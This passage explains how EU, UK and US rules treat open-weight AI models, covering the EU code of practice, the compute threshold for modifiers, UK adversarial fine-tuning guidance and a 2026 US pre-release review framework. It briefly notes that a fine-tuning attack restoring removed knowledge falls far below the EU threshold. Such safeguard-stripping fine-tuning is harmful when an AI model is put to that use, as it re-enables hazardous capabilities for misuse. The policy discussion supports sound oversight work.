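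As of January 2026, Meta and the major Chinese developers had not signed the code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Act still applies to them if they offer their models in the EU, but they have to show compliance another way.

People who modify a model rarely take on a provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, they do so only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The largest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1/150 of that threshold. Someone who restores removed knowledge and shares the result would normally fall far below the threshold, although other laws might apply.

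British guidance is advisory. The UK AI Security Institute calls worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step before an open-weight release. Its researchers consider it especially important to curate the training data and to give auditors full access to the model. They also provide a checklist for developers to report how they managed the risks.

In the United States, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is draft federal guidance, with appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on hacking. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release, and in August the White House showed companies a framework for the tests. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the framework asks developers to voluntarily submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking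 abilities, though open models might face review later if their abilities improve sharply.

Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check its exact terms. Press accounts describe an exemption for American open models, while MacCarthy reads it as covering Chinese ones too. The government does test some open models after their release. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has been looking for companies that can quickly set up newly released open-weight models for it to evaluate.
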